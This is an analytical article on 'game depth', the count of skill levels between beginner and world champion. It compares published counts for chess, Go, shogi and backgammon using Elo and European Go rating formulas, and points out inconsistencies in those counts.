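# Game depth measured by the number of skill levels between beginner and world champion

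## How the steps from beginner to champion are counted

Game depth is the number of steps in skill between a beginner and the world champion. Every step is the same gap in strength, with the stronger player scoring, say, 75% against the weaker. Chess has a depth of about 11 by this measure, and published counts usually put the Asian board game Go far higher. The backgammon writer Bill Robertie and the Hungarian author László Mérő originated the measure, and others have since used versions of it to compare very different games.

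Noughts and crosses is at the bottom of the range. In *The New Chess World Champion*, the computer scientist and chess master Kenneth Regan (2014) imagines a beginner who blocks an immediate threat of three in a row and otherwise moves at random. An experienced player can score over 75% against that beginner by taking a corner when moving first and winning a few games when moving second. There is nothing more to learn, so the depth is about 1.

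In computer chess, "depth" means the number of moves ahead that a program looks, which is only loosely related to the number of skill levels in a game. In the 2014 engine championship that Regan describes, Stockfish routinely searched deeper than Komodo but lost the final to it by 33.5 points to 30.5.

Depth is also different from the number of possible positions, which people often use to argue that one game is "bigger" than another. Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues (2015), in *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model*, object that the number of positions is not always well defined when players cannot see everything, and that it does not indicate whether a game takes long to learn. For example, a game on an enormous board in which a die roll picks the winner has a vast number of positions but no steps of skill. A contest of who is taller has no positions, yet a participant in the forum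 discussion *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth* pointed out that it would have a depth of seven billion if the ruler were accurate enough. A high count of steps is therefore evidence that results vary widely between people, but not that the variation comes from skill.

### The procedure

The count starts with a beginner who knows the rules and little else. The first step is to the weakest human player who reaches a chosen score against that beginner. The next step is to the weakest player who reaches the same score against the player just found, and so on up to the world champion. The depth is the number of steps. Choosing the weakest qualifying player each time keeps the steps as small as the chosen score allows, which makes their number as large as possible.

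Cauwet and colleagues define depth slightly differently, as the largest number of players in a line where each wins at least 60% of the time against the next. Their figure is one higher than a count of steps because it counts the players rather than the steps between them. The difference hardly matters for chess, but it doubles the depth of noughts and crosses from 1 to 2.

Nobody carries out the procedure literally. It would require a long match for every candidate at every step, and even after 100 games without draws, a measured score of 75% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Ratings provide a shortcut, because a rating system has already used many game results to place players on a single scale.

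### From expected score to the size of a step

The threshold applies to the expected score, which is the average number of points per contest, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Draws make this different from the chance of winning. A player who wins half the games and draws the rest scores 75%, as does a player who wins three quarters and loses the rest. The difference matters in chess because draws are common. Berg found in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* that evenly matched players rated 2500 and above draw about half their games.

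Arpad Elo built his rating system so that the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score. If the stronger player is D points ahead, the expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

The United States chess federation still rates its established players with this formula (Glickman and Doan, 2025, *The US Chess Rating system*). A rating gap of zero gives each player an expected score of 50%. A gap of 400 gives the higher-rated player 10/11, or about 91%, equivalent to odds of ten to one. Only the difference between ratings matters, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change any prediction.

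To get the size of a step, run the formula backwards. Rearranging gives E/(1 − E) = 10^(D/400), where the left side is the odds in favour of the stronger player. Taking logarithms and writing p for the threshold,

D = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p)).

The rating gap D is therefore about 174 times the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p).

The table shows this calculation for four thresholds. It also gives the rating gaps from the conversion table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), and the number of steps in a range of 2,200 points.

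| Threshold | Odds | Log-odds | Step by the formula (Elo points) | Step in FIDE's table | Steps in 2,200 points, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 | 70.4 | 72 | 31.2 |
| 70% | 2.33 to 1 | 0.85 | 147.2 | 149 | 14.9 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 | 190.8 | 193 | 11.5 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 381.7 | 366 | 5.8 |

FIDE's figures differ because they follow a normal curve, which they match to within about a point. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, assumed that a player's performances scatter around an average in this bell shape. *Some comments on the Rating system*, from an older FIDE handbook, calls the formula a close approximation to FIDE's tables. The two stay close up to a score of 75% but are 16 points apart by 90%, which is one reason to be wary of counts that rest on very lopsided results.

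Most authors round the 75% step to 200 points. The US federation was already using player classes 200 points wide when Elo arrived, according to the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of course notes. Elo kept that width and defined it statistically as one standard deviation of an individual's performances. A lead of exactly 200 points gives an expected score of 76%, not 75%. According to the notes, the error comes from treating the square root of 10, about 3.16, as 3.

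### The same chess players, counted four ways

Regan assigns a rating of 600 to a chess beginner, meaning a young adult who has just started, and 2800 to the champion, Garry Kasparov in 1990. The difference is 2,200 points, or 11 steps of 200 points each.

The number of steps depends on the threshold. The same range holds about 31 steps at 60%, 15 at 70%, and 6 at 90%. (The last two figures are rounded up, since the range falls slightly short of 15 and 6 full steps.) "Chess has a depth of 11" and "chess has a depth of 31" therefore describe the same range in different units, and a count can't be interpreted without its threshold.

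If the formula holds, a 75% step is about 2.7 times as long as a 60% step (1.10 divided by 0.41), so multiplying a count of 75% steps by 2.7 gives the equivalent count of 60% steps. A 90% step is exactly as long as two 75% steps.

### Why the steps add up only under the Elo model

That last equality relies on a strong assumption of the Elo model, that odds multiply. Suppose Anna scores 75% against Ben, and Ben scores 75% against Carl. Each result is odds of three to one, so Anna should have odds of nine to one against Carl, a score of 90%. Since multiplying odds means adding their logarithms, the two rating gaps of 191 points add up to 382.

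Rating gaps between real players may not add up this way. In *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) describe a family of three-player games in which the ranking is clear but the addition fails. To put numbers on their example, suppose Anna scores 60% against Ben and 60% against Carl, while Ben scores 90% against Carl. Anna beats both and Ben beats Carl, so the order is clear. Adding the gaps from Carl to Ben and from Ben to Anna gives 382 + 70 = 452 points, or more than six steps at 60%, but comparing Anna with Carl directly gives 70 points, or one step. Ben also collects more points than Anna in a round robin (1.3 against 1.2), so a fitted Elo rating places him above her even though she beats him.

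Cycles are a more serious problem. If Anna beats Ben, Ben beats Carl and Carl beats Anna, a definition based only on comparisons between neighbours will count the three as successive levels, although none of them is the best. Chess seems fairly free of this problem. When Bertrand and colleagues kept only the pairs of strong online players who had met more than 80 times, their method recovered a fully ordered game. The video game StarCraft II was less ordered, even with more than 200 meetings per pair.

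A clear order of players is not enough to justify adding up the steps, and the evidence goes against the Elo model, which assumes that only the difference between two players' true strengths matters. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) tested this assumption on eight sets of records, including chess games among 185,000 players and Go games among 426,000. It estimated ratings from some of the games, then checked whether knowing both players' ratings, rather than only the difference, improved predictions for the rest. Under the Elo model it should not have, but it did in all eight sets. With that many games, a test can detect quite small departures from the model, and Elo-type ratings still predicted results better than more flexible models in six of the eight sets, including chess and Go. This is reassuring about single steps but less so about a long chain of them, because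 very strong and very weak players seldom meet, and predictions can be good for the games that do take place while the total is wrong.

Berg studied wide rating gaps in about 2.1 million chess games between players rated at least 2000. Players much weaker than their opponents scored better than the formula predicts. At a gap of 417 points, the favourite's shortfall was about 4 percentage points of expected score, enough to cancel the advantage of playing white. Some of this may come from errors in the ratings rather than the formula, since a player rated far above an opponent is more likely than not to be overrated. Among chess programs, Berg found that favourites did better than predicted, so no single correction fits both humans and programs.

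FIDE does not rely on the formula for large rating gaps. For players rated below 2650, it treats any gap above 400 points as 400. It has also had to shorten part of its scale. According to the University at Buffalo notes, FIDE's statistician Jeff Sonas found that ratings below 2000 had become poor predictors, and on March 1, 2024 the federation compressed the 1000–2000 range into 1400–2000. This reduced the distance between players previously rated 1000 and 2000 from five 200-point steps to three.

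A match between a beginner and the world champion can't practically test the Elo formula, which gives odds of about 316,000 to one over a gap of 2,200 points. Any total has to come from adding up the gaps between neighbouring players. Under the Elo model, this sum should equal the range found by comparing only the strongest player with the weakest, but the two disagreed in experiments on computer players by Cauwet and colleagues. They preferred the sum because it stays closer to the ladder of players, which seems right. A ladder built from actual results is still valid if the model fails, but the steps can no longer be counted by dividing a rating range by a step size, and the factor of 2.7 for moving between thresholds no longer applies.

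### Four choices behind every count

The threshold is a convention, and nothing in chess or Go favors 75% over 60%. FIDE calls its own scale arbitrary. A threshold near 50% would produce an enormous number of steps too small to notice, while one near 100% would make the count depend on rare upsets. Elo chose his class width on practical grounds, because within one class the weakest player on a good day plays about as well as the strongest on a bad one.

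The number of steps also depends on what counts as one contest. In chess it is normally a single game. Regan notes that in tennis it could be a game, a set or a match. The better player's expected score rises with the length of the contest, so the same two people are more steps apart over a match than over a game.

The beginner's rating is the least certain part of the count. Someone who "knows the rules" could be an adult after a weekend of practice or a six-year-old at a first school tournament. Starting the count at 600 gives 11 steps. Starting at 100, the lowest American chess rating, gives 13.5, and starting at 1200, Elo's upper limit for novices, gives 8.

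The champion is easier to identify than the beginner, but must be human, and the champion's rating depends on the year. Magnus Carlsen was rated 2872 when Berg wrote, about a third of a step above Kasparov's 2800. By the Buffalo notes' count, including computers would add four steps even though no person had learned to play better.

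## Counts made by expert judgement

The best-known counts of depth come from people who knew one or two games well and also judged games they knew less well. If a game had ratings or grades, they could divide the range by the size of one skill level, but for other games they guessed.

### Mérő's classes

Mérő set out the measure in a book on human thinking and artificial intelligence, published in Hungarian in 1989. People who knew both chess and Go well agreed that Go was much deeper, but their reasons were vague, so he wanted a way to measure depth.

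He started from the everyday remark that one player is in a different class from another. He defined a class difference as an expected score of at least 75% and counted the classes from beginner to world champion. He called the 75% completely arbitrary and thought that 60% or 90% would leave his argument unchanged. He preferred 75% because neighbouring grades of chess player, such as second class and first class, differed by about that much.

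Mérő derived about 13 to 15 steps for Go from players' grades. His rating scale for chess puts a beginner at 1300 and the world champion a little above 2700, which implies about seven steps of 200 points. Go would then be about twice as deep as chess, a difference Mérő considered surprisingly large and objectively measured.

Mérő's comparison of chess and Go is less firm than he suggested, because it depends heavily on the chess beginner's rating. A rating of 1300 is above Elo's upper limit for novices, and someone who had just learned the moves would be far weaker. If the beginner is rated 600 instead, as in *The New Chess World Champion*, Mérő's champion is between 10 and 11 steps away, and Go is only about a third deeper than chess. The Go count would also have to increase if its beginner, too, was well past learning the rules.

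Mérő applied the idea more loosely to team sports. He judged ice hockey and basketball to be much deeper than football, because many more skill classes separate the best team in an average school class from the world champions. He restated this by saying that the world's tenth-best team has a much better chance against the champions in football than in basketball, but that comparison tests something different because it covers only the top teams. A sport could have ten closely matched teams at the top and still have many skill classes between them and the school teams. Mérő suspected that football and basketball would be equally deep if one could count the steps between individual players, and that the difference comes from how the team game works. He gave no figures for any sport.

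### Robertie's complexity numbers

Bill Robertie, twice world backgammon champion, came to the measure by asking how much of backgammon is luck. In The Gammon Press' *Comparing Games of Skill and Chance* (2014), a reissue of his original article, he argues that this question has no answer. If one person calls the game 80% luck and another calls it 90%, no experiment could show who is closer. Game results could in principle settle, however, how many steps separate the best player from a beginner.

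The article first appeared in *Inside Backgammon*, volume 2, number 1. Cauwet and colleagues date it to 1980, which is too early, because the magazine, which Robertie edited with Kent Goulding, began at the start of 1991 (Bray 1998, *R.I.P. Inside Backgammon, 1991–1999*). The publisher's catalogue page, The Gammon Press' *Inside Backgammon 1992*, lists volume 2 under 1992, so Mérő's count came about three years earlier.

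Robertie counts down from the best player in the world, using a threshold of 75%. He calls each step a "skill differential" and the number of steps the game's "complexity number".

The threshold is 70–75% in two earlier reprints. One is a newspaper column, *Backgammon* (Bray, 1995), and the other is a longer text that a participant posted in the online discussion *Which game is more skillful* (Perry and helmet, 1999). Robertie puts the chess champion at 2800 and a complete beginner at zero. By the Elo formula, that gap contains 14 full steps at a 75% threshold but 19 at 70%. His own figure of 14 equals 2,800 divided by 200.

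Robertie also defines what counts as one contest, which Mérő did not. A tournament chess game lasts four to five hours, so he looks for a contest of about that length in every other game. In backgammon he uses a 25-point match, because a single game takes only a few minutes. In Scrabble he suggests a best-of-five series, and in poker a long session between two players. This makes the figures easier to compare, but the results can be surprising. A reader who commented on Regan's post applied the same rule to tennis, from high-school players to professionals, and judged the sport to be about as deep as Go.

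Bray printed Robertie's table in 1995 as follows:

| Game | Complexity number |
|---|---|
| Go | 40 |
| Chess | 14 |
| Scrabble | 10 |
| Poker | 10 |
| Backgammon | 8 |
| Draughts (checkers) | 8 |
| Blackjack | 2 |
| Craps | 0.001 |
| Lotteries | 0.0000001 |
| Roulette | 0 |

The fractions near the bottom are best read as "almost none". They can't be counts, because a chain of players can't have a thousandth of a step. Taken literally, 0.001 of a 75% step would give the best craps player an expected score of about 50.03% against a beginner, and it would take more than three million contests to bring the standard error down to the size of that edge.

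The larger numbers also vary in quality. Robertie gives a calculation only for chess. For backgammon, he extended existing rating systems downward to include beginners and called the result "an intelligent guess". He says the only games on his list that he has real experience of are chess, backgammon and no-limit hold'em, a form of poker. The most striking number in the table, the 40 for Go, therefore comes from someone with no real experience of the game, and none of the three reprints explains how he got it.

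In the 2014 version, Robertie revised one entry, from poker at 10 to no-limit hold'em at 8, without saying why. He declined to guess at gin rummy or Othello, and he left out bridge because it is not a two-player game.

One participant in the 1999 discussion objected that poker does not fit the scheme, because a good player wins by reading the opponent's involuntary signals. This is not much of a problem for the measure, because it is based on results, and a win from spotting a bluff counts as much as one from calculating the odds.

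### The 60% chain

The game designers George Skaff Elias, Richard Garfield and Karl Robert Gutschera proposed a similar test in their 2012 book *Characteristics of Games*. It counts the players in a 60% line, as Cauwet and colleagues later did. Gilbert and Wells (2018) describe the test in *Ludometrics*, a paper on measuring luck. Chess would have a line of 10 to 15 players and the dice game Yahtzee only 2 or 3, so Yahtzee involves much more luck. Gilbert and Wells think the method captures the right idea, though at low resolution, and would be difficult to carry out.

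A line of 10 to 15 players has 9 to 14 steps, but this count doesn't agree with Robertie's 14 because 60% steps are much smaller than his. By the Elo formula, 9 to 14 of them cover only about 630 to 990 rating points, while Regan's range for chess is 2,200 points and Robertie's is 2,800.

Draws may explain part of the gap. Gilbert and Wells write of a 60% win rate, and if that means outright wins, each step covers a larger rating difference than a 60% expected score would. For example, if the stronger player wins 60% of games, draws 30% and loses 10%, the expected score is 75%, and a range of 2,200 points fits a line of 12 players, which is within the 10 to 15. But beginners draw much less often than masters, so a real line would be longer than 12. The simpler explanation is that 10 to 15 was a rough illustration.

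### Regan's recollection

Regan took the term "depth" from *Ways of Thinking*, the 1990 English edition of Mérő's book, but his figures came from a discussion of the book that he saw in the 1990s and did not keep. In *The New Chess World Champion*, he gave its estimates from memory: draughts and backgammon at 10, chess and bridge at 11, shogi (Japanese chess) at 14 and Go at 25.

Only the chess figure can be checked, since it follows from his ratings for beginner and champion. The Go figure conflicts with the book under discussion, in which Mérő put Go at 13 to 15 levels with the same 75% threshold. Starting from a weaker beginner would raise Mérő's count, but it would have to add at least 10 levels to reach 25. In chess, lowering the beginner's rating from 1300 to 600 adds only three and a half levels.

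Regan tells a story to support the claim that shogi has many skill levels. He and the grandmaster Larry Kaufman had similar chess ratings for four decades. When they played shogi, Kaufman started without his rook and bishop and still won easily, then said that the world champion could probably beat him with the same handicap. In chess, Regan would be fairly confident of beating anyone who gave him an extra bishop. But a handicap is not worth the same in both games. In chess, the player with extra material can trade pieces until the advantage decides the game, while in shogi, players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. The story shows that the gaps between shogi players can be large, but it doesn't give a number of levels.

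### The counts side by side

The table gives all figures as steps. Two sources count the players in a line instead, so their figures here are one lower than published.

| Source | Threshold | Contest | Chess | Go | Other games | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mérő (1989) | 75% | Not stated | About 7 (implied) | 13–15 | None | Chess ratings and Go grades |
| Robertie (1992) | 70–75% | Four to five hours of play | 14 | 40 | Scrabble 10, poker 10, backgammon 8, draughts 8 | Ratings for chess, a guess from ratings for backgammon, no basis given for the rest |
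| Elias, Garfield and Gutschera (2012) | 60% | Not stated | 9–14 | None | Yahtzee 1–2 | Apparently an illustration |
| Regan (2014) | 75% | Not fixed | 11 | 25 | Shogi 14, bridge 11, backgammon 10, draughts 10 | Ratings for chess, memory for the rest |
| Cauwet and colleagues (2015) | 60% | Not stated | At least 15 | At least 39 | Chinese chess 13, shogi 10, draughts 7, backgammon 3 (all at least) | Ratings, combined with Robertie's table |

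All four sources that cover both games give Go two to three times as many levels as chess. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the sources are not independent. Regan's figures go back to a discussion of Mérő's book, and Cauwet and colleagues relied partly on Robertie. The four sources therefore fall into two groups, whose counts for Go differ by a factor of nearly three.

With a 75% threshold for both counts, the size of the step can't explain this disagreement. Under the Elo model, the champion's odds of beating a beginner are about 5 million to one with 14 steps and about 12 billion billion to one with 40. Even if Robertie's steps were all at 70%, his 40 would equal about 31 steps at 75%, still more than twice Mérő's figure.

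### Where the spread in the chess counts comes from

The three chess counts that use a threshold of about 75% run from 7 to 14, and nearly all of the difference comes from the beginner's rating. Mérő's beginner is rated 1300, Regan's 600 and Robertie's zero. Lowering the beginner's rating from 1300 to zero adds six and a half steps of 200 points. The remaining half step comes from the champion's rating, which is a little over 2700 for Mérő and 2800 for Robertie.

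The next table fixes the champion at 2800 and varies the beginner and the threshold, using the Elo formula.

| Beginner's rating | Steps at 60% | Steps at 70% | Steps at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1300 (Mérő) | 21.3 | 10.2 | 7.9 |
| 600 (Regan) | 31.2 | 14.9 | 11.5 |
| 0 (Robertie) | 39.8 | 19.0 | 14.7 |

Rating a beginner at zero almost doubles the count, and lowering the threshold for a step from 75% to 60% multiplies it by 2.7. Together, these changes raise the count for chess from about 8 steps to about 40, the number Robertie gave Go.

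Counts made at a 60% threshold should be much larger than those made at 75%, but the published figures are about the same size. Cauwet and colleagues' figure of at least 15 steps covers only about 1,060 rating points, less than half of Regan's range. They present it as a lower bound, so it isn't wrong, but it is too low to be useful. These chess figures, all roughly 10 to 15, seem to agree only because the table of published counts mixes units.

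The count also depends on how draws are treated. The version of Robertie's article in the 1999 discussion defines a step as a 70–75% chance of winning "discounting draws", which could mean leaving out drawn games. If 30% of games end in a draw and the stronger player wins 75% of the rest, the expected score is 67.5%. That corresponds to a gap of 127 points instead of 191, and Regan's range would then contain 17 steps.

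A reader of *The New Chess World Champion* reached a similar figure, 17 or 18, by a rough calculation. The reader argued that winning at chess requires playing significantly better than the opponent, while in Go and shogi playing slightly better is enough, because draws are rare. Regan replied that draws are a legitimate part of the contest, and that a weaker player who plays for draws and takes advantage of a blunder has earned the points. This seems right for counting steps within chess, since the measure uses results. It is less convincing as a basis for comparing chess with Go, because a rule that abolished draws would add steps to chess without anyone having learned to play better.

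### Calculated figures and repeated ones

Only a few of these numbers come from repeatable calculations: Robertie's and Regan's figures for chess, Mérő's figure for Go, and the chess figure implied by Mérő's ratings. Robertie's other figures are guesses or have no stated basis, and Regan's other figures are recollections.

The guesses gained authority as people passed them on. The participant who posted Robertie's article in 1999 called it "as near to a scientific answer as we will have". The blog post *what do games tell us about intelligence* (2016) quotes the researcher Johan Ugander, who describes 8 levels for backgammon, 14 for chess and 40 for Go as Robertie's "finding". Ugander takes the numbers as given and asks how deep the imitation game would be, referring to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person.

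Cauwet and colleagues also settled on 40 for Go, but their 40 is not the same result as Robertie's. They said that Robertie had used their 60% definition. They converted a count from European Go ratings into 60% steps, then chose 40 "as suggested in Robertie's paper". However, the reprints of Robertie's article all give a threshold of 70% or more, and forty steps at 75% would be about 108 steps at 60%.

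Their Go count agrees much better with Mérő's. Converted to a 75% threshold, their 39 steps become about 14, in the middle of his range of 13 to 15. Both calculations contradict Robertie's count of 40, which no calculation supports. If Go has about 14 steps at 75%, it is no deeper than chess as Robertie counted it, with a beginner rated zero. It is twice as deep only if the chess beginner is as strong as Mérő's. Whether Go is deeper than chess therefore depends on whether the two counts start from equally weak players.

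## Counts read off rating lists in chess, Go and shogi

Rating lists allow the same calculation for chess and Go, so they can settle part of the disagreement about Go. A count needs a rating for the beginner, a rating for the champion and a formula that converts rating gaps into expected scores. The main difficulty is the beginner's rating in chess and the formula in Go, where a 100-point gap corresponds to a different expected score among beginners than among experts. Unless stated otherwise, one level below is the rating gap that gives the stronger player an expected score of 75%, and the counts include any fraction of a level left at the end.

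### Chess

The champion's rating hardly affects the count, and Carlsen's 2872 serves here as the top of the range.

The count depends heavily on the beginner's rating, and the figures in use describe different people. Regan's 600 is for a young adult who has just started. Pratesi, in *The Go Ranking System of Arpad Elo*, puts beginners at 1000 or somewhat below and counts about ten ranks up to 2800, though he calls the lower limit "rather undefined". In *Playing other abstract board games?*, an online discussion started by Thomas (2013), one participant had heard 1000 described as a bright beginner, and another took 300 for a raw beginner. Since the definition asks for someone who knows the rules and little else, 600 fits it better than 1000 or Mérő's 1300, and an even lower rating is possible.

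With Carlsen at the top, chess has 13.5 steps from a beginner rated 300, 11.9 from 600, 9.8 from 1000 and 8.2 from 1300.

These counts assume that the Elo formula holds along the whole scale. The best evidence on wide gaps comes from Berg, who found that favourites rated 417 points above their opponents scored about 88%, 4 percentage points less than the formula predicts. The formula predicts 88% for a gap of about 340 points. If every gap in chess were overstated in the same proportion, the count from 600 would fall from 11.9 to 9.7. This correction is probably too large, because errors in the ratings explain part of the shortfall and a step is only 191 points wide.

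Berg's human players were all rated at least 2000, so his data don't cover the lower part of the scale, where 7.3 of the 11.9 steps lie. FIDE's correction of March 2024 suggests that this part was too long. A player whom FIDE moved from 1000 to 1400 is now 7.7 steps below Carlsen instead of 9.8. Both pieces of evidence suggest that 11.9 is more likely too high than too low.

Cauwet and colleagues also conclude that the Elo model handles large differences in strength badly. They suggest borrowing from the statistics of exams, where some models include a fixed minimum chance of success. In chess, this minimum would account for the rare game in which the champion blunders or falls ill. It would greatly change a beginner's predicted score against Carlsen but barely affect the count of skill levels, because each step compares two players of fairly similar strength.

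### What one Go rank is worth

Go players traditionally measure strength in handicap stones, extra stones that the weaker player places on the board before the game starts. Adjacent ranks differ by roughly one stone. The student ranks, called kyu, count down as a player improves, from about 30 kyu for someone who has just learned the rules to 1 kyu. The next rank is 1 dan, and the dan ranks count up from there. Professionals have a separate dan scale with much smaller gaps.

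The European Go Federation (EGF) assigns these ranks ratings 100 points apart, so 20 kyu is 100, 1 kyu is 2000 and 1 dan is 2100. Unlike chess ratings, these ratings measure strength in handicap stones rather than winning chances. The *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, an online tool, states that EGF ratings are not Elo ratings and have to be converted first.

A one-stone difference in strength affects the chance of winning more between strong players than between beginners, even though a stone is the same head start on the board at every level. A beginner can lose far more than one stone's worth in a single blunder, so a small difference in strength often fails to decide the game. Strong players make fewer such mistakes, so a small lead usually lasts. The European Go Federation's *EGF Official ratings system* gives this greater consistency as the reason its formula changes with rating. Under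 the version used until 2021, a 20-kyu player had a 38% chance of beating someone one rank stronger, a 1-dan player 27% and a 7-dan player 19%.

That formula gave the weaker player a winning chance of

1 / (1 + e^(D/a)),

where D is the rating gap and a is a number that depends on the weaker player's rating. It fell from 200 at 20 kyu to 70 at 7 dan and above. A 75% step is a × ln 3, or about 1.1 times a, so it shrank from 220 points at the bottom to 77 at the top.

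### Ravera's thirteen classes

S. Ravera counted the steps in Go from the EGF's database and posted the result on a French mailing list, where Cauwet and colleagues found it. He put a beginner at 100 points, or 20 kyu, and a 9-dan player at 2900. He estimated the rating gap that gives the stronger player a 75% chance of winning: 400 points from 20 to 6 kyu, 300 from 5 to 3 kyu, 200 from 2 kyu to 3 dan, and 100 from 4 to 6 dan.

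Adding these gaps from the bottom gives the following chain:

The ranks are 20 kyu, 16 kyu, 12 kyu, 8 kyu, 4 kyu, 1 kyu, 2 dan, 4 dan, 5 dan, 6 dan, 7 dan, 8 dan and 9 dan.

The chain has 13 classes of player, separated by 12 steps. The first four steps, of 400 points each, cover the first 16 ranks, while near the top each rank is a separate step. Ravera's figures stop at 6 dan, so the last three steps assume that the 100-point gap continues above it.

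To convert this to their 60% threshold, Cauwet and colleagues multiplied 13 by 2.7 and got 35. The factor should be applied to the 12 steps between the 13 players, which gives 12 × 2.7, or about 32 full steps and 33 players. They thought 35 was probably too low because Ravera had to use whole ranks and could not place a player at, say, 1.4 dan. A second set of Go ratings added a few more levels, and they settled on 40.

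For weak players, Ravera's gaps are almost twice as wide as the EGF's formula implied. At 20 kyu, a 75% chance of winning required a rating advantage of 400 points by his estimate, but only 220 by the formula. He presumably worked from recorded results, and the EGF later also found that its formula made these gaps too narrow.

### Go under the current European formula

In 2019, several national associations asked the EGF to revise its ratings, and it set up a commission. A commission member explained in the online discussion *New EGF algorithm implemented* that the original formula had been little more than a guess, because few results were available in 1996. Twenty years of tournament games showed that the expected winning rates needed correcting, and the new formula took effect in April 2021, according to a post in *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020*.

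Docs.rs' *skillratings 0.29.0*, the documentation of a software library for ratings, contains the new formula. If the weaker player is rated w and the stronger s, the odds in favour of the stronger are

((3300 − w) / (3300 − s))^7.

Each player's strength therefore depends on how far their rating is below a ceiling of 3300. A player is expected to win 75% of games against an opponent whose distance from the ceiling is about 1.17 times as large, so each 75% step closes about 14.5% of the remaining distance.

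The table shows how many EGF points make up one 75% step under the two formulas and in Ravera's estimates.

| Weaker player | EGF rating | Formula until 2021 | Ravera | Current formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kyu | 100 | 220 | 400 | 465 |
| 11 kyu | 1000 | 170 | 400 | 334 |
| 5 kyu | 1600 | 137 | 300 | 247 |
| 1 dan | 2100 | 110 | 200 | 174 |
| 5 dan | 2500 | 88 | 100 | 116 |

Ravera is much closer to the current formula than to the one in force when he made his count.

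The current formula also makes counting simpler, because odds multiply exactly along a chain of players. Dave de Vos, a commission member who posts as gennan (2020), pointed out in *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020* that the ordinary Elo formula is unsuitable when the value of a rating point changes along the scale. Under the old formula, for example, comparing a 20-kyu player directly with a 9-dan player gave a gap of 12.7 steps, but counting one step at a time over the same range gave about 21. Both methods give 13.2 under the current formula.

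To count the steps over any range, take the logarithm of the odds and divide by the logarithm of three:

steps = 7 × ln((3300 − w) / (3300 − s)) / ln 3.

From 20 kyu to 9 dan, the distance to the rating ceiling falls from 3,200 points to 400, a factor of 8. The odds of the 9 dan beating the 20 kyu are therefore 8^7, or about 2.1 million to one, which equals 13.2 steps. This is a new calculation from the published formula, and the result is close to Ravera's 12 whole-rank steps.

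The best players in the world are stronger than 9 dan on this scale. De Vos, quoted in a post by betterlife, put a world champion at roughly 10 dan, which is a rating of 3000, and the best Europeans at about 8 dan. Raising the top of the range to 3000 gives 15.1 steps from 20 kyu.

The bottom of the range should also be lower. For years the European Go Federation (EGF) gave no rating below 100, so it grouped everyone weaker than 20 kyu together. *The official database of Go tournaments in Europe* reports that the Belgian association wanted a floor of 40 kyu, so that young novices could have realistic ratings, and that the EGF chose 30 kyu. Starting at 30 kyu, or −900 points, adds 1.7 steps and brings the total to 16.8. A floor of 40 kyu would have added another 1.4 steps.

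### How far the Go count can be trusted

A critic in *New EGF algorithm implemented* worried that misrated players had distorted the new formula. If the weaker player wins 20% of games at a certain rating gap, but a fifth of the pairs are really equal in strength, the true figure for the other pairs is only 12.5%. Such errors make every gap look less decisive than it is, which would make the count of skill levels too low. The critic then simulated the ordinary random movement of ratings and found that it had a negligible effect on winning rates. The simulation did not cover players who are badly misrated for other reasons, such as those who have improved by playing online.

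Most of the evidence comes from games between players of similar strength. In a typical European tournament, opponents are about 100 points apart on a scale more than 3,000 points long. These games work well for counting skill levels, because the count adds up small gaps and doesn't require a beginner to play a champion.

The lowest ranks are less certain because weaker players often play with handicaps. A participant in the discussion that Thomas started asked whether handicaps add up, so that if A can give B two stones and B can give C four, A can give C six. gennan reported that the handicap games in the EGF's records fit its ranks fairly well, with an average error of not much more than one rank, but that there were too few for accurate figures. An error of one rank at 20 kyu is only about a fifth of a step.

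Another objection in that discussion was that the ranks from 30 to 20 kyu, which a beginner passes through quickly, cover about as many rating points as those from 1 kyu to 9 dan. If the two ranges counted equally, the total would depend heavily on people who can barely play. But converting rating points into winning chances with the current formula gives 1.7 steps for the beginners' range and 7.5 for the experts' range.

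The top of the count is less certain than the bottom. Few games in European tournaments involve anyone above 8 dan, so the 3.3 steps from there to the world champion depend on the shape of the formula. Near the ceiling, small differences in rating also become large differences in odds. A champion rated 2940, the EGF's old figure for a 9-dan professional, would be 1.2 steps below one rated 3000. De Vos assumed that the best programs play at about 12 dan. The formula would put them exactly seven steps above the human champion, but no European tournament has tested this.

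The exact form of the formula matters less. The commission's interim version, with a ceiling of 3200 and a power of 6, gives 15.0 steps from 20 kyu to a champion rated 3000, and the final version gives 15.1. Giving every rank the same value changes the count more. Pratesi reports that East Germany's Go commission adopted the chess curve unchanged in 1989, so that a two-rank advantage gave a 76% chance of winning at every level. Its scale has 11.5 steps from 20 kyu to 4 dan, while the current European formula gives 8.1 over the same range.

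### Shogi

The steps in shogi can't be recounted in the same way, because neither source that gives a figure includes ratings for a beginner and a champion. Regan's figure of 14 steps is from memory. Cauwet and colleagues give a depth of at least 11 players, or 10 steps, without showing the calculation.

The two figures are compatible only because the second is a weak lower bound. Ten steps at 60% equal 3.7 steps at 75%. If the steps are nearer 70%, as they seem to be for chess in the same table, ten of them equal 7.7. Shogi would then have at least about 4 or 8 steps at 75%, depending on which percentage is right, and neither minimum shows whether it is deeper than chess.

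A proper count for shogi would need amateurs and professionals on one scale, with enough games between neighbouring levels to connect a beginner to the champion. Shogi has kyu and dan grades, but amateur and professional grades are separate, and giving every grade the same value would be misleading, as it is in Go. Draws would cause little trouble, since *The New Chess World Champion* reports that fewer than 2% of shogi games are drawn.

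### An inconsistency in the best-known table

Cauwet and colleagues define depth with a threshold of 60% and give the matching step as 70.4 Elo points. Their table lists chess with a range of 2,300 points and a depth of at least 16 players. Dividing 2,300 by 70.4 gives 32.7, so the range fits 32 full steps and 33 players, about twice the depth listed in the table. This calculation is not in the paper.

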